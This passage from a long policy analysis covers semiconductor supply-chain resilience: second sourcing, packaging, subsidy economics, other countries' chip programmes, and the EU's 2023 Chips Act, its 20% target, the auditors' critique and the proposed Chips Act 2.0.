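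A second source for an advanced chip needs its own layout, masks and tests. Big customers may think this worthwhile. According to American Affairs, Nvidia and Qualcomm were reportedly considering moving a significant part of their 2 nm designs from TSMC to Samsung, despite Samsung's yield problems. Smaller companies can rarely afford to design the same chip twice. A potential second source can also leave the market, as GlobalFoundries did when it gave up on 7 nm chips. Kanungo and colleagues estimate that losing AMD's orders to TSMC cost GlobalFoundries about $4.3 billion.

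Redesigning chips or the software that runs on them can make it cheaper to have a second supplier. More standard chip architectures might let several fabs make the same chip, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* in Issues in Science and Technology, though rival companies would need a reason to cooperate. In 2021 Tesla rewrote software so that its cars could use different microcontrollers. Doing the same was harder for carmakers whose parts suppliers wrote the software.

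Interchangeable chips protect better against swings in demand than against swings in supply. In Kanungo and colleagues' model, selling a large chip as a smaller one, as manufacturers do today, avoided 20% of the losses from swings in demand but none of those from swings in supply. Designing chips to be interchangeable doubled the reduction in demand losses and slightly reduced supply losses. To cut supply losses by nearly half, the company had to spread its production so that its orders would not all fall short at once.

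Long contracts protect one buyer partly by leaving less supply for the others, as the memory shortage shows. They add to total supply only when a chipmaker uses the promised income to build capacity it would not otherwise have built. They cannot secure chips from a fab destroyed by fire, and they usually excuse the supplier if a government blocks exports.

Companies can take these steps themselves, but in a very severe disruption their preparations may not make up for a weak supply chain (*Operations & Supply Chain Management*, 2025). Governments have more influence over where the world's chips come from. Campanella and Haigh (2025) argue that the United States cannot rely on bringing production home and should use its alliances, because the chain is already spread across so many countries. The argument is even stronger for Europe, which has less of the chain at home. But South Korea and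 Japan, two of the most useful allies, are close to Taiwan, and a third, the United States, was ready in 2025 to ration AI chips to Poland.

Monitoring is inexpensive, but officials lack the data. The European Commission says authorities cannot see who supplies whom, how much capacity suppliers have or how much stock they hold. Companies have this information but worry that sharing it would reveal trade secrets. Public documents are a partial substitute. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a language model to identify risks and opportunities in the published documents of five companies. The model produced 76,207 scored items, and a check found 92.6% of them valid. Its ranking of the risks matched the experts' only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect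 agreement. Trade restrictions ranked as the main risk for the companies as a group, a result most people in the industry would have expected. The method may help officials decide where to look, but annual reports seldom reveal how much stock a company has left of a particular part, such as diodes.

### Fabs at home, packaging abroad

A domestic fab protects against a foreign government's export ban only if the later production steps are also out of that government's reach. Suppose the second source in the 26-week example is a European fab that sends its wafers to the same Asian packaging plant as the main supplier, and that plant stops. The second source then contributes nothing, and the manufacturer loses 18 weeks of output instead of 10.2. Nexperia's customers were in this position in October 2025.

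The United States has the same problem at a larger scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) urged Washington to divide its chip subsidies sensibly between fabs and packaging. Shih and Lin (2026) report in *Where the U.S.'s Chip Strategy Is Still Falling Short* that American fabs still depend on Asia for much of their testing and packaging. The work is labour-intensive, and Asia has lower costs, trained workers and established clusters of suppliers. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, more than a year after its first fab there reached volume production (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

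Packaging plants cost far less than leading-edge fabs, so moving some of them to Europe may be one of the cheaper ways to gain resilience. This would help most with chips that European fabs already make, such as diodes and power chips.

### Why fabs cost more in Europe

A 2023 book from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, described moving some production home as an "insurance policy". For Europe, the premium is the extra cost of making chips there. The consultancies Decision and Yole Group, whose study the European Commission cites, estimate that fabrication costs about 16% less in the United States or Japan than in the EU. At that rate, a fab that costs €2 billion a year to run in the EU would cost about €320 million less in either country. The gap with Taiwan, South Korea and China is larger.

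The Commission also says that building a fab in South Korea costs about half as much as in the EU. A gap that large is hard to explain, because most of a fab's budget is spent on machines, which sell at similar prices everywhere. If machines took 70% of the budget, even a free building would lower the total by only 30%. The estimate may cover only the building, or it may subtract Korean tax breaks from the cost.

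Capital is the largest production cost, and European chipmakers pay more for it. They are smaller than their main rivals, their shares trade less easily, and investors demand a higher return. Electricity in Europe has cost roughly twice as much as in the United States and China in recent years. European wages are slightly lower than in some competing countries, but social security contributions and lower productivity more than offset this advantage. Land is a minor cost, and European land prices are in the middle of the range.

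Permits take 10 to 18 months in the EU, compared with about six in South Korea and Taiwan, according to industry reports. The delay comes before a company has bought most of its machines, so it probably costs less in interest than a similar delay later would. It still matters for leading-edge chips, because a node is the newest on the market for only about two years.

Policy could reduce some of these disadvantages. Governments can issue permits faster, and cheaper power would help every factory. A construction subsidy does not lower a fab's electricity bill, so a plant can open with public money and still struggle to compete. The Commission expects EU capacity to grow by at least 30% between 2023 and 2030, but it forecasts that Europe's share of world capacity will stay at 8.1% because other regions are also adding capacity.

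### The economic case for subsidies

Companies choose how much to spend on resilience by looking at their own losses. Suppose a chipmaker could keep some spare capacity for €20 million a year. Without it, interruptions would cost the chipmaker an average of €5 million a year and its customers €60 million. The spare capacity is worth having for the chipmaker and its customers together, but the chipmaker would lose €15 million a year by providing it. Economists call the customers' loss an externality, a cost that the company making the decision does not bear. A subsidy of a little over €15 million a year would make the spare capacity profitable for the chipmaker.

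Customers could pay for the spare capacity themselves, but they often don't know which fab they depend on, and a carmaker that paid to keep one open would also help its rivals. A shortage that hits all carmakers may not even be bad for business, since some made record profits in 2021.

The think tank Employ America says that chips are a general-purpose technology used in almost every major supply chain, so the harm from a shortage spreads unusually far. It blames past American policy for an industry in which many firms design chips and very few can make them.

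The externality argument is sound, but it justifies paying only for spare capacity, stocks or a right to be served first, which is narrower than what most chip subsidies cover. A subsidised fab that runs at full capacity and sells to the highest bidder helps little in an emergency unless the government has attached conditions. Governments also hope that companies near a new fab will gain skills from it. Knowledge in this industry crosses borders easily, so a country that pays for such learning has to share the benefit.

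### The case against them

Governments can bid against each other for the same plant. If Germany and Japan each thought a fab was worth €4 billion to them, a chipmaker planning to build just one could play them off against each other until the winner offered nearly that much. The bidding would add no chips to the world's supply, and taxpayers would have handed the gain to the company's shareholders. The European Commission cites the danger of subsidy races within Europe as a reason to act at EU level. But a race between continents can give governments some of the resilience they are paying for if it moves a fab from Taiwan to Dresden or Kumamoto, because that reduces the risk that one war stops all production.

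Overcapacity can similarly both help and harm resilience. Idle fabs let buyers find another supplier quickly, but they cause heavy losses for their owners, and companies without subsidies are likely to close first. Europe could therefore be less resilient after a glut of Chinese mature-node chips than before it.

The best-supported objection to chip subsidies is that they are poorly targeted. The shortage that helped persuade the US Congress to act was mainly of chips made on mature nodes, but the law reserved only $2 billion of its $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies for them. In China, Wuhan Hongxin promised a fab costing about $20 billion with local government support, then collapsed without making any chips for sale. Salkić and colleagues take the cancellation of Intel's and Wolfspeed's planned fabs in Germany as a sign that financial incentives alone are not enough.

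*A New Policy Toolbox for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that even well-chosen fabs leave other weaknesses in place. The Ford study suggests a fairer way to judge any subsidy than counting the wafers it adds. Officials could ask which products would run out first if a given supplier stopped, and whether the subsidised project would make supplies of them last longer. Few programmes publish such assessments.

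### What other governments have done

| Country | Main support | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $52.7 billion under a 2022 law, plus a tax credit of 25%, raised to 35% in 2025 | Bring leading-edge production home |
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion (roughly $65 billion) planned for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Regain lost manufacturing, including at 2 nm |
| South Korea | Tax credit of 20% for large companies since 2025, plus cheap loans | Keep its lead in memory |
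| China | State investment fund with CNY 687 billion (about $95 billion) raised in three rounds since 2014 | Replace foreign chips |

The totals are not directly comparable. China's fund buys shares that may gain value, and local governments add their own money. A tax credit has no fixed budget, so its cost rises with every fab companies build.

American policy has produced the most visible result. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix makes 4 nm chips, and Apple says the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple devices in 2026. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, that the fab was already contributing to profits. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to build outside Asia, although almost any leading-edge fab should make money during an AI boom.

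TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production of 3 nm chips there until the second half of 2027. The third fab should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the company added $100 billion in July for at least four more fabs and for packaging, bringing its total commitment to $265 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the groundbreaking, and GeekRadar reports that TSMC had to correct the figure.

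Subsidies explain only part of this. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the law passed, and its grants of $6.6 billion are about 2.5% of what it now plans to spend. The tax credit is worth much more, but as Congress wrote it, it covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, which may help explain a groundbreaking in December. The Trump administration has also threatened tariffs on imported chips. Intel, which received the largest grant, has delayed its Ohio fabs until 2030 or later. In August 2025 the government turned grants it had not yet paid Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

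A speaker at the forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *Reimagining Supply Chains for National Resiliency* (2025) thought the United States might at best have 20 to 30% of advanced logic capacity by the early 2030s. That would be a substantial second source, but by the same calculation as in the 26-week example, buyers would still be short of chips for most of a long outage in Taiwan.

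Japan has subsidised one cautious project and one riskier one. It offered TSMC up to ¥476 billion, around 40% of the cost, for a fab in Kumamoto that makes chips at 28 to 12 nm. Sony and Denso, which need such chips, took shares in it. Production began in December 2024, about 32 months after construction started, while a very similar plant in Dresden is likely to take about 40 months. The riskier project is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it by 2025. Rapidus made its first 2 nm test transistors that year, but it has no record of making chips in volume, and it will need large customers who trust it more than TSMC or Samsung.

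South Korea mostly lets its companies choose what to build and then covers part of the cost through tax breaks, which avoids the risk of backing new companies. Samsung and SK Hynix are earning record sums from memory chips, though this is due more to the AI boom than to the tax breaks. The policy does little for the rest of the world's resilience because the largest new sites are around Yongin, near Seoul, where much of the country's chip production is already located.

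China has been spending the longest and has gained the most capacity, particularly in mature nodes. SMIC has even made 7 nm chips with older lithography machines, though China still cannot meet its own needs for AI chips. Some of the projects it funded have failed, and in 2022 investigators detained several of the state fund's managers on suspicion of corruption. Beijing seems willing to accept that waste in order to depend less on the United States. European governments have much less freedom to fail on that scale because they have to justify each project under state-aid rules.

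## The 20% target and the European Chips Act of 2023

The EU aims to make at least 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. This target comes from its digital policy. The Commission's Digital Compass, a plan for the digital transition published in March 2021, applied the target to "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips. The European Parliament and national governments adopted it in the Digital Decade decision of December 2022. The Chips Act of 2023 has no production target, so the Commission judges the Act's success by the 20% target.

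### What the 20% was meant to count

The Digital Compass defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nm, a stricter limit than the usual 7 nm, and sustainable chips as those ten times as energy-efficient as the standard in 2021. Europe's share of cutting-edge chips, so defined, was zero in 2020. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), only two companies then made 5 nm chips, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea.

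The Commission nevertheless started from a baseline of 10%, the share of revenue that EU-headquartered companies earned across the whole supply chain, including from ASML's machines and mature-node chips. The auditors rightly called this baseline inconsistent with the target, because going from making none of the world's most advanced chips to making a fifth of them means creating a new industry rather than doubling an existing one. The Commission's progress reports still use the revenue measure, so they do not track the target that the decision describes.

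The 20% figure seems to come more from history than from calculation. Neelie Kroes's earlier goal of doubling production was part of a 2013 strategy to bring Europe's share of chip production closer to its share of world GDP. In 2021, 20% was again twice the baseline. It also matched the EU's share of the end-user market for chips, which the European Commission puts at 20%. But matching production to use would not by itself secure supply, because Europe could still lack the types of chips its factories need.

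National governments never divided the target among themselves. The auditors visited Germany, Italy and the Netherlands and found that none of their digital roadmaps gave a national contribution. Officials and chipmakers told the auditors that the 20% was an aspiration and that they did not expect to reach it.

### Research and pilot lines

The Chips Act took effect on 21 September 2023 and has three parts, which the Commission calls pillars. The first is a research programme with up to €3.3 billion of EU money. It is meant to help European companies manufacture European institutes' inventions, which have often been made elsewhere. The European Court of Auditors examined two earlier EU projects, both led by a Dutch equipment maker, that developed technology for 5 nm and 3 nm chips. Chipmakers use the resulting equipment mainly outside the EU.

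Most of the money goes to pilot lines, which are small production lines where companies can test a new process on industrial machines before buying their own. The EU and national governments split the cost about equally.

| Pilot line | Technology | Lead institute | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoIC | Logic chips below 2 nm | imec, Belgium | €1,400 million |
| FAMES | Low-power chips with an insulating layer under the transistors (FD-SOI) | CEA-Leti, France | €829 million |
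| APECS | Advanced packaging | Fraunhofer, Germany | €733 million |
| PIXEurope | Chips that process light | ICFO, Spain | €380 million |
| WBG | Power chips in silicon carbide and similar materials | CNR, Italy | €351 million |

The five lines were starting up at the end of 2025, and the European Commission expected them to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. It is too early to know whether companies that test a process there will also build their factories in Europe.

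The programme also includes a design platform, which will give start-ups online access to design software and ready-made circuit blocks that they could hardly afford alone. Europe needs this support because its firms earn only about 1% of the world's fabless revenue, but the Commission did not expect the platform's first users until the second half of 2026. Every member state now has a competence centre that offers companies training and technical advice. Six smaller pilot lines will make chips for quantum computers.

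A Chips Fund invests in young companies. Its €300 million budget for start-ups ran out within two years, after 24 companies had received an average of €12.5 million each. That is a useful sum for a small firm, but designing a single leading-edge chip can cost hundreds of millions.

### State aid for first-of-a-kind plants

EU law generally stops governments from giving companies subsidies that distort competition in the single market, and it normally allows aid for factories only in poorer regions. The second pillar and guidance the Commission published in 2022 explain when the Commission will make an exception for a chip plant.

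First, a company and a national government agree on a plant and a subsidy, and the government notifies the European Commission. The plant must be a first-of-a-kind facility, which the Commission defines as one offering a process or product that is not yet substantively present in the EU and that nobody has committed to build there. The novelty can be in energy use, reliability or materials as well as in the node, so a mature-node plant can qualify.

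The Commission then checks that the subsidy is no larger than the funding gap, the amount by which the plant's costs exceed its expected income. If a plant would cost €8 billion over its lifetime and earn €6 billion, both in today's money, the government could pay up to €2 billion. The money comes from national taxpayers. The Commission can refuse a subsidy, but it has little power to decide which plants companies build or where. According to industry representatives, approval takes 10 to 12 months.

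The owner of a first-of-a-kind plant can also apply for it to be recognised as an "integrated production facility" or, if it reserves capacity for outside customers, an "open EU foundry". Either status brings faster permits and priority access to the pilot lines. In return, the owner must prioritise certain orders in a crisis. Four plants had one of these statuses by October 2025.

In 2024 one company applied for the status without asking for a subsidy, because it wanted to reassure investors. The Commission rejected the application because the plant had to be first-of-a-kind to qualify. It now describes the refusal as an unintended consequence of tying the two together. The rule looks perverse, since Europe benefits when a company accepts crisis duties without public money.

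### A crisis stage that has never been used

The third pillar deals with shortages. Officials from the Commission and all member states meet on the European Semiconductor Board, where they map the supply chain and look for warning signs. If a serious disruption threatens essential products in certain critical sectors, such as energy, health, transport or defence, the Commission can propose a crisis stage. The Council, which represents national governments, then decides whether to activate it. Activation gives the Commission three tools:

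- **Information requests:** it can ask companies in the chip supply chain about their capacity and current disruptions.
- **Priority orders:** it can require plants with the special status to serve customers in critical sectors first.
- **Joint purchasing:** it can buy chips on behalf of governments that ask it to.

The Council had never activated the Act's crisis stage by June 2026, when the European Commission published its evaluation. According to the Commission, no disruption had met the legal test, in some cases because the affected sectors were not on the Act's list of critical sectors. This is probably why the EU did not activate the crisis stage over Nexperia, since the missing diodes threatened car factories first and the list includes transport but not carmaking. The Commission also lacked the evidence to show quickly whether critical sectors were in danger, so it set up a small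 task force with experts from eight member states to find out. China began easing its export block within about a month.

Activating the crisis stage would not have released many diodes. The plants that must accept priority orders will not be running until 2028, and the Commission had not yet written the detailed rules. Even with both in place, Nexperia's finished chips would have been in Dongguan. The Commission was also still working out how to carry out joint purchasing, which covers governments' own needs and so could not have supplied Volkswagen.

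Information requests could have helped more, by showing who had spare diodes and which factories would run out first. But the Commission can send them only after the Council has declared a crisis, and it needs company data to establish that there is one. Voluntary reporting has not solved the problem. Companies have made little use of the Commission's alert system, and several governments have not submitted full lists of their key chip companies. On 24 November 2025, the Commission and the member states ran an exercise simulating a shortage and concluded that officials need a mandate to collect reliable data before a crisis.

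### The €43 billion and the €80 billion

When the Commission proposed the Act, it announced more than €43 billion of "policy-driven" investment by 2030 and expected companies to invest about as much again. Most of the €43 billion was money that the Commission hoped others would spend. The European Court of Auditors traced it to these sources:

| Expected source | Amount |
|---|---|
| EU funds managed directly by the Commission and its chip research partnership | €4.5 billion |
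| Other EU funds | €1.4 billion |
| National governments | €35.3 billion |
| Equity investment that the public funds should attract | €2.1 billion |
| **Policy-driven total** | **about €43 billion** |
| Further private investment | about €43 billion |

The EU directly manages about 5% of the full €86 billion. National governments were to provide four fifths of the policy-driven part, including €21.9 billion for first-of-a-kind plants. Another €8.1 billion is for a joint microelectronics project approved in 2023, in which 14 member states support research and early production at 56 companies.

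The Commission now prefers a different figure, the more than €80 billion of investment that it says the Act has "catalysed". Its evaluation attributes €32 billion to eleven first-of-a-kind plants, €20 billion to the joint microelectronics project and about €25 billion to other projects that companies have announced or are preparing. These add up to €77 billion, and the €3.7 billion for pilot lines probably accounts for the rest. Only the first two, which total €52 billion, have formal approval, and companies have not yet spent all of that.

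In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2025) had already claimed more than €80 billion, all of it for manufacturing capacity. A year later the total was the same but included research. Intel had cancelled its German project in the meantime, which may be one reason the total did not grow.

### How many plants have approval

Official counts of approved first-of-a-kind plants range from four to more than twenty, mainly because they were made at different times.

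| Time of count | Approvals | Investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | €10.2 billion of aid and €21 billion of private money | European Court of Auditors |
| February 2025 | 6 | Not given | European Commission, reply to the auditors |
| November 2025 | 11 | More than €32 billion | European Commission, evaluation |
| November 2026 | More than 20 | More than €33 billion | European Commission, news article |

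The auditors report €21 billion of private investment in the four early plants, but the Commission's evaluation lists the same plants at about €23 billion in total, so the auditors' figure probably includes most of the aid.

The latest count of approvals comes from the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, published on 17 November 2026. The number of approvals had roughly doubled in a year, while the investment total had risen by only about €1 billion. The newer projects may be small, or the total may leave out those whose cost is confidential, as it did for three of the first eleven. The Commission may also have removed cancelled projects. In any case, the number of approvals is a poor guide to how much Europe is building.

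### Dresden, Catania, Novara and Magdeburg

The TSMC joint venture in Dresden is the Act's clearest success so far. Germany is contributing €5 billion, about half the cost. The European Commission considers the project on schedule and expects it to reach full capacity in 2029. The owners have promised to put German and other EU orders first in a supply crisis. According to the Commission, the subsidy and Saxony's existing cluster of suppliers, research institutes and trained workers were both essential. Infineon and GlobalFoundries also have approval for projects in Dresden.

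In Catania, STMicroelectronics has approval for a €730 million plant for silicon carbide wafers and a €5 billion plant that will turn such wafers into power chips. The second plant has the special status. The company planned to start production there in 2026 but to reach full capacity only in the early 2030s, too late to contribute much to the 2030 target.

The Singaporean company Silicon Box plans to build a €3.2 billion advanced packaging plant in Novara, northern Italy. The plant would fill one of the largest gaps in Europe's semiconductor supply chain. In December 2024, the Commission approved €1.3 billion in Italian aid for the project, but the approval does not oblige Silicon Box to build the plant.

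Intel's project in Magdeburg was by far the most ambitious. In March 2022 Intel announced a fab for 1.5 nm chips, and Germany offered it €10 billion. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Wrocław, Poland, that would have served the fab. By then Intel was losing money and market share, and its new chief executive wanted to build capacity only where there was demand. Magdeburg was planned purely as a foundry but had no committed customers for its most advanced chips. Building in the EU was also expensive, and IDC estimates that it takes €1.45 of investment there to match €1 in Taiwan.

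Losing Magdeburg also removed the most direct route to the 20% target. The auditors had found 13 approved or planned first-of-a-kind projects. Only two would make chips below 5 nm, and the chipmaker behind both had already put them on hold.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed chip policy from May 2013 to July 2024. Its staff interviewed officials and 14 of the largest recipients of public money, and examined ten projects in detail. The Court concluded that the Act had given policy new momentum and made reasonable progress, but was very unlikely to meet the 20% target. It cited an IDC forecast for the Commission that the EU's share of revenue would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030.

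The auditors criticised the Commission for preparing the Act without an impact assessment and without fully evaluating why the 2013 strategy had failed. Much of that strategy ran only to 2020, so a review was overdue before the crisis began. The auditors warned that the Act could fail for the same reasons.

They also found that the Commission could not tell whether the Act was working. The research pillar has nine indicators but no target values, and the state-aid pillar has no measurable targets. Companies and governments do not have to report how a subsidised plant is progressing, so the Commission was tracking planned investments partly through press releases. This is a serious weakness because the programme depends heavily on funding from others.

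The money was also far too little for the target. ASML estimated in 2022 that Europe would need to invest $66 billion by 2030 to keep an 8% share of chip production and $264 billion to reach 20%. ASML sells the machines that such investment would buy, so a high estimate would serve its interests. But even half of the $264 billion would exceed the €86 billion the Commission hoped for.

Finally, the auditors worried about paying companies for what they would have done anyway. Projects may start before the Commission approves their aid, which speeds up construction but favours companies that are ready to go ahead without help. Among the 14 recipients, approved public funding rose from €2.3 billion in the 2014–2020 budget period to €9.2 billion in the first part of the next, while the companies' own planned contribution rose from €6.1 billion to €14.1 billion. The companies' contribution per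 euro of public funding therefore fell from €2.65 to €1.53. This does not prove waste, since a factory in an expensive location may need more help than a research project.

The European Commission only partly accepted the auditors' main recommendation, an urgent "reality check" in 2025. It agreed to reassess the target, but as part of the review already planned for 2026. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' special report No 12/2025* (2025), national ministers sided with the auditors and asked for a reality check and for clearer, measurable goals.

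### The Commission's own evaluation

The review came out in June 2026 alongside the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would repeal the 2023 Act. The review is more favourable than the auditors' report, but its figures support much the same conclusion about the target. The Commission expects EU manufacturing capacity to be more than 38% higher by 2030 with the approved plants running, but that would only keep Europe's share at around 8%. Europe's share of revenue could even fall, because the new plants will mostly make cheaper mature-node chips.

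The Commission's best argument is that Europe would have done worse without the Act. An IDC study that it requested estimated that the EU's share of revenue would have dropped from 8.5% to 5.9%. If so, holding steady is an achievement. But the estimate depends on how much companies would have invested without subsidies, which the auditors thought nobody had established. Intel turned down €10 billion, so subsidies do not guarantee that a company will build, although it is much harder to tell which of the other plants needed them.

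Another claim is that annual investment has risen fivefold, to €8.5 billion. The comparison exaggerates the increase. The earlier figure covers only private investment from 2013 to 2021, while the new one includes public money and counts projects when the Commission approves them, often years before the company has spent the full amount.

The consultation results are also less favourable than they look. In the public survey, 62% of respondents said the second pillar fully or partly met its aims, but only 5% said "fully". For the pilot lines' role in moving research into production, the figures were 59% and 14%. Many respondents work in the industry that receives the money.

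The Commission acknowledged that its influence is limited. It has no EU budget for factory subsidies, so the plants follow national priorities and each government's willingness to pay. About 20 of its staff worked on the Act, while the American chip-subsidy office started with about 120. The Commission's internal quality-control board initially rejected the impact assessment to which the evaluation is attached, then approved it with reservations on 30 March 2026. According to the European Commission, the board complained, among other things, that the Commission had not properly analysed the risk of inefficient spending.

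### What it takes to double a market share

Europe's share rises only if its revenue grows faster than the world's. The required lead is:

yearly growth relative to the world = (target share ÷ starting share)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

To rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 20% in 2030, Europe's share of the world market would have to grow by (20 ÷ 9.8)^(1/8) − 1, or about 9.3% a year. If the world market grew by 8% a year, European revenue would have to grow by about 18% a year for eight years. To reach the forecast of 11.7%, Europe's share would have to grow by only 2.2% a year.

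Both look harder from the 8.8% that the Commission reports for 2025, although that figure is not fully comparable with the older one.

| Starting point | Share in 2030 | Yearly growth needed beyond the world's |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% in 2022 | 11.7% | 2.2% |
| 9.8% in 2022 | 20% | 9.3% |
| 8.8% in 2025 | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| 8.8% in 2025 | 20% | 17.8% |

The Commission said in 2022 that Europe had to quadruple its output to reach the 20% target, because it expected the world market to double by 2030 and Europe would also have to double its share of that market. Between 2012 and 2022, European chip capacity rose by 63%, according to the European Court of Auditors, but Europe's share still fell.

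The AI boom has made the target even more remote. Logic and memory chips had the largest gains in 2025, the European Parliament notes, and Europe makes almost no memory and no AI chips to speak of. Suppose, for illustration, that European companies sell 12% of the world's non-memory chips and no memory. Their share of the whole chip market is then:

Europe's share = share of non-memory chips × non-memory chips' part of the market

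Gartner forecasts that non-memory chips will fall from 73% of the market in 2025 to 46% in 2026. If European companies made no memory chips and kept 12% of non-memory sales, their share of the whole market would fall from 8.8% to 5.5%, even though their sales would rise by 22%. To reach 20% of the 2026 market without making memory, they would need 43% of non-memory sales. Europe's share would probably fall further than in this example, because much of the non-memory growth is in AI chips.

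The official share should fall less than this because it also counts equipment and materials, and ASML earns more when Samsung and TSMC expand. But a collapse in memory prices would raise Europe's share even if no European fabs were added. Because the share depends so much on the price of South Korean memory, it is a poor guide to whether a German carmaker can get its microcontrollers.

### A shortage of mature chips and a target for advanced ones

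Critics say a target for the newest chips was the wrong response to a shortage of older, simpler ones. The mismatch is real, and the European Court of Auditors illustrated it with a July 2022 Commission survey in which 43 companies projected their needs up to 2024, mostly for chips at 65 to 90 nm. More than 30% of the EU's imports of mainstream chips came from China. The auditors did not say that the Act neglected such chips, because they found this hard to judge without an impact assessment.

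The European Commission replied that the Act covers both kinds, and its spending supports this. None of the first eleven approved plants will make leading-edge chips in the usual sense. TSMC's Dresden plant will make chips no smaller than 12 nm, Infineon's will make power and analogue chips, and several others will use silicon carbide or FD-SOI, which suit cars and industrial machines. Research funding leans more towards the leading edge, with 38% of the money for the five main pilot lines going to the one for chips below 2 nm.

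There is also a reasonable case for looking beyond current demand. A survey of existing companies will always favour the chips they already buy, and Europe has few firms that design advanced chips partly because it has so little of the advanced-chip industry. If policy only followed today's orders, Europe might never enter the faster-growing part of the market. But the Magdeburg fab was the main attempt to enter it, and it failed partly for lack of customers. The Act offered money for factories but did much less to create demand for their chips.

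The spending also fits European industry better than the EU's original plan would have. If Intel had gone ahead, Germany would have given it twice as much for a leading-edge plant as TSMC is getting for the Dresden plant that will supply carmakers. But even the better-targeted plants could not have relieved the shortage that prompted the Act. The Dresden plant will start production more than four years after that shortage largely ended, and it will not make the simple diodes that carmakers could not get from Nexperia in 2025.

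## Technological sovereignty and the proposed Chips Act 2.0

The Chips Act of 2023 supported new factories, but the EU never settled how much of the chip industry it wanted to control. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a successor, known as the Chips Act 2.0, as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The Commission uses this term to mean preserving "Europe's ability to choose its own path" and reducing excessive dependence on others. It also promises to stay open to trade and partnerships, so sovereignty does not require Europe to make everything it uses.

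### Four aims that lead to different spending

European politicians often treat technological sovereignty, strategic autonomy, self-sufficiency and indispensability as the same goal. Each would spend public money differently.

Technological sovereignty is about having a choice of suppliers. European carmakers rely on foreign suppliers for the processors that run self-driving systems, and changing supplier can mean rewriting a lot of software. A government could give them more choice by funding a processor based on RISC-V, an open set of basic commands that any chip designer can use without a licence. Carmakers could then switch designers more easily, wherever the chips were made.

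The term "strategic autonomy" comes from defence policy and means being able to act when allies disagree. For a military operation that the United States opposed, European forces would need AI chips and targeting software that no American company could stop supporting. Spending on this goal would go into European software and a modest stock of processors, because a fab would be a slow and expensive way to meet such a small need.

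Self-sufficiency means making everything at home. A government with this aim would build a memory fab even if South Korea were a perfectly reliable supplier. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) put the likely cost of such a fab at €15 to 30 billion.

Indispensability means controlling a step of the supply chain that others need. Photonic chips, which carry data as light, could cut the energy that AI data centres use to move data, and Europe is strong in photonics research. A government seeking indispensability would invest in photonics and leave memory chips to South Korea. If American data centres came to need European photonic chips, the US government would have more reason to keep allowing AI chip sales to Europe. Investing in photonics would not help a phone maker that is short of memory chips today.

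The proposal's aims compete for money. Even at the lower estimate, a memory fab would cost about 40 times as much as the EU's photonics pilot line. The proposal nevertheless pursues indispensability, resilience and prosperity together, in both leading-edge and mature-node chips. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, objected to this in January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026), the first draft did not define how much sovereignty the EU wanted for each type of chip. The revised version set these levels, but the Board still asked for evidence to support them.

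### Strategic projects

The biggest change from the 2023 Act is that EU money could help pay for factories, alongside national subsidies. Under Article 13 of the proposal, the Commission could give grants to "strategic projects", which must involve more than one member state and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The Chips Joint Undertaking, the EU's research partnership with governments and industry, would invite bids. A good project that won no money could still get strategic-project status, which brings faster permits.

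The European Commission describes six areas for such projects. Its cost estimates combine public and private money, and it does not specify how much would come from taxpayers.

| Project | What it would do | Estimated investment |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge plant | Make and package advanced chips, including AI chips | €20 to 40 billion |
| Memory fab | Make memory, possibly starting with a pilot line | €15 to 30 billion |
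| Leading-edge chip design | Design chips for AI, supercomputers, defence and telecoms | €8 to 12 billion |
| AI chips and systems | Build prototypes of complete AI server racks | Not given |
| Car processor | Design a RISC-V processor for self-driving cars | Not given |
| Weak links in the supply chain | Add packaging, circuit boards, materials or equipment where needed | Not given |

The three estimates total between €43 billion and €82 billion. The upper figure is close to the €86 billion of public and private investment that the Commission hoped for in 2022, most of which was also supposed to come from sources other than the Commission.

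The project for weak links responds most directly to recent supply disruptions. The Commission cites Nexperia and suggests a contract packaging plant that would mainly serve European industry. The plant would probably be one of the cheapest projects on the list and could help carmakers years before a leading-edge fab opened.

### What would change from the 2023 Act

The European Parliamentary Research Service describes the 2023 Chips Act as too focused on building very large factories, with too little attention to advanced design, packaging, materials and demand. The proposed Chips Act 2.0 would cover more of the supply chain and give the Commission new powers.

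| Subject | 2023 Act | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| EU money for factories | None | Possible for strategic projects |
| First-of-a-kind projects | Chip plants, chipmaking equipment and its key parts | Adds materials, circuit boards, packaging substrates and some chip design |
| Permits | Fast-track treatment without a fixed limit | 12 months from a complete application |
| Public purchasing | No rules on where chips come from | Buyers can ask bidders about their chip supply |
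| Company data before a crisis | Voluntary | Commission can demand it |
| Stockpiles and second sources | Left to companies | Commission can require them in exposed sectors |
| Test for declaring a crisis | Serious shortage that endangers critical sectors | Unchanged |

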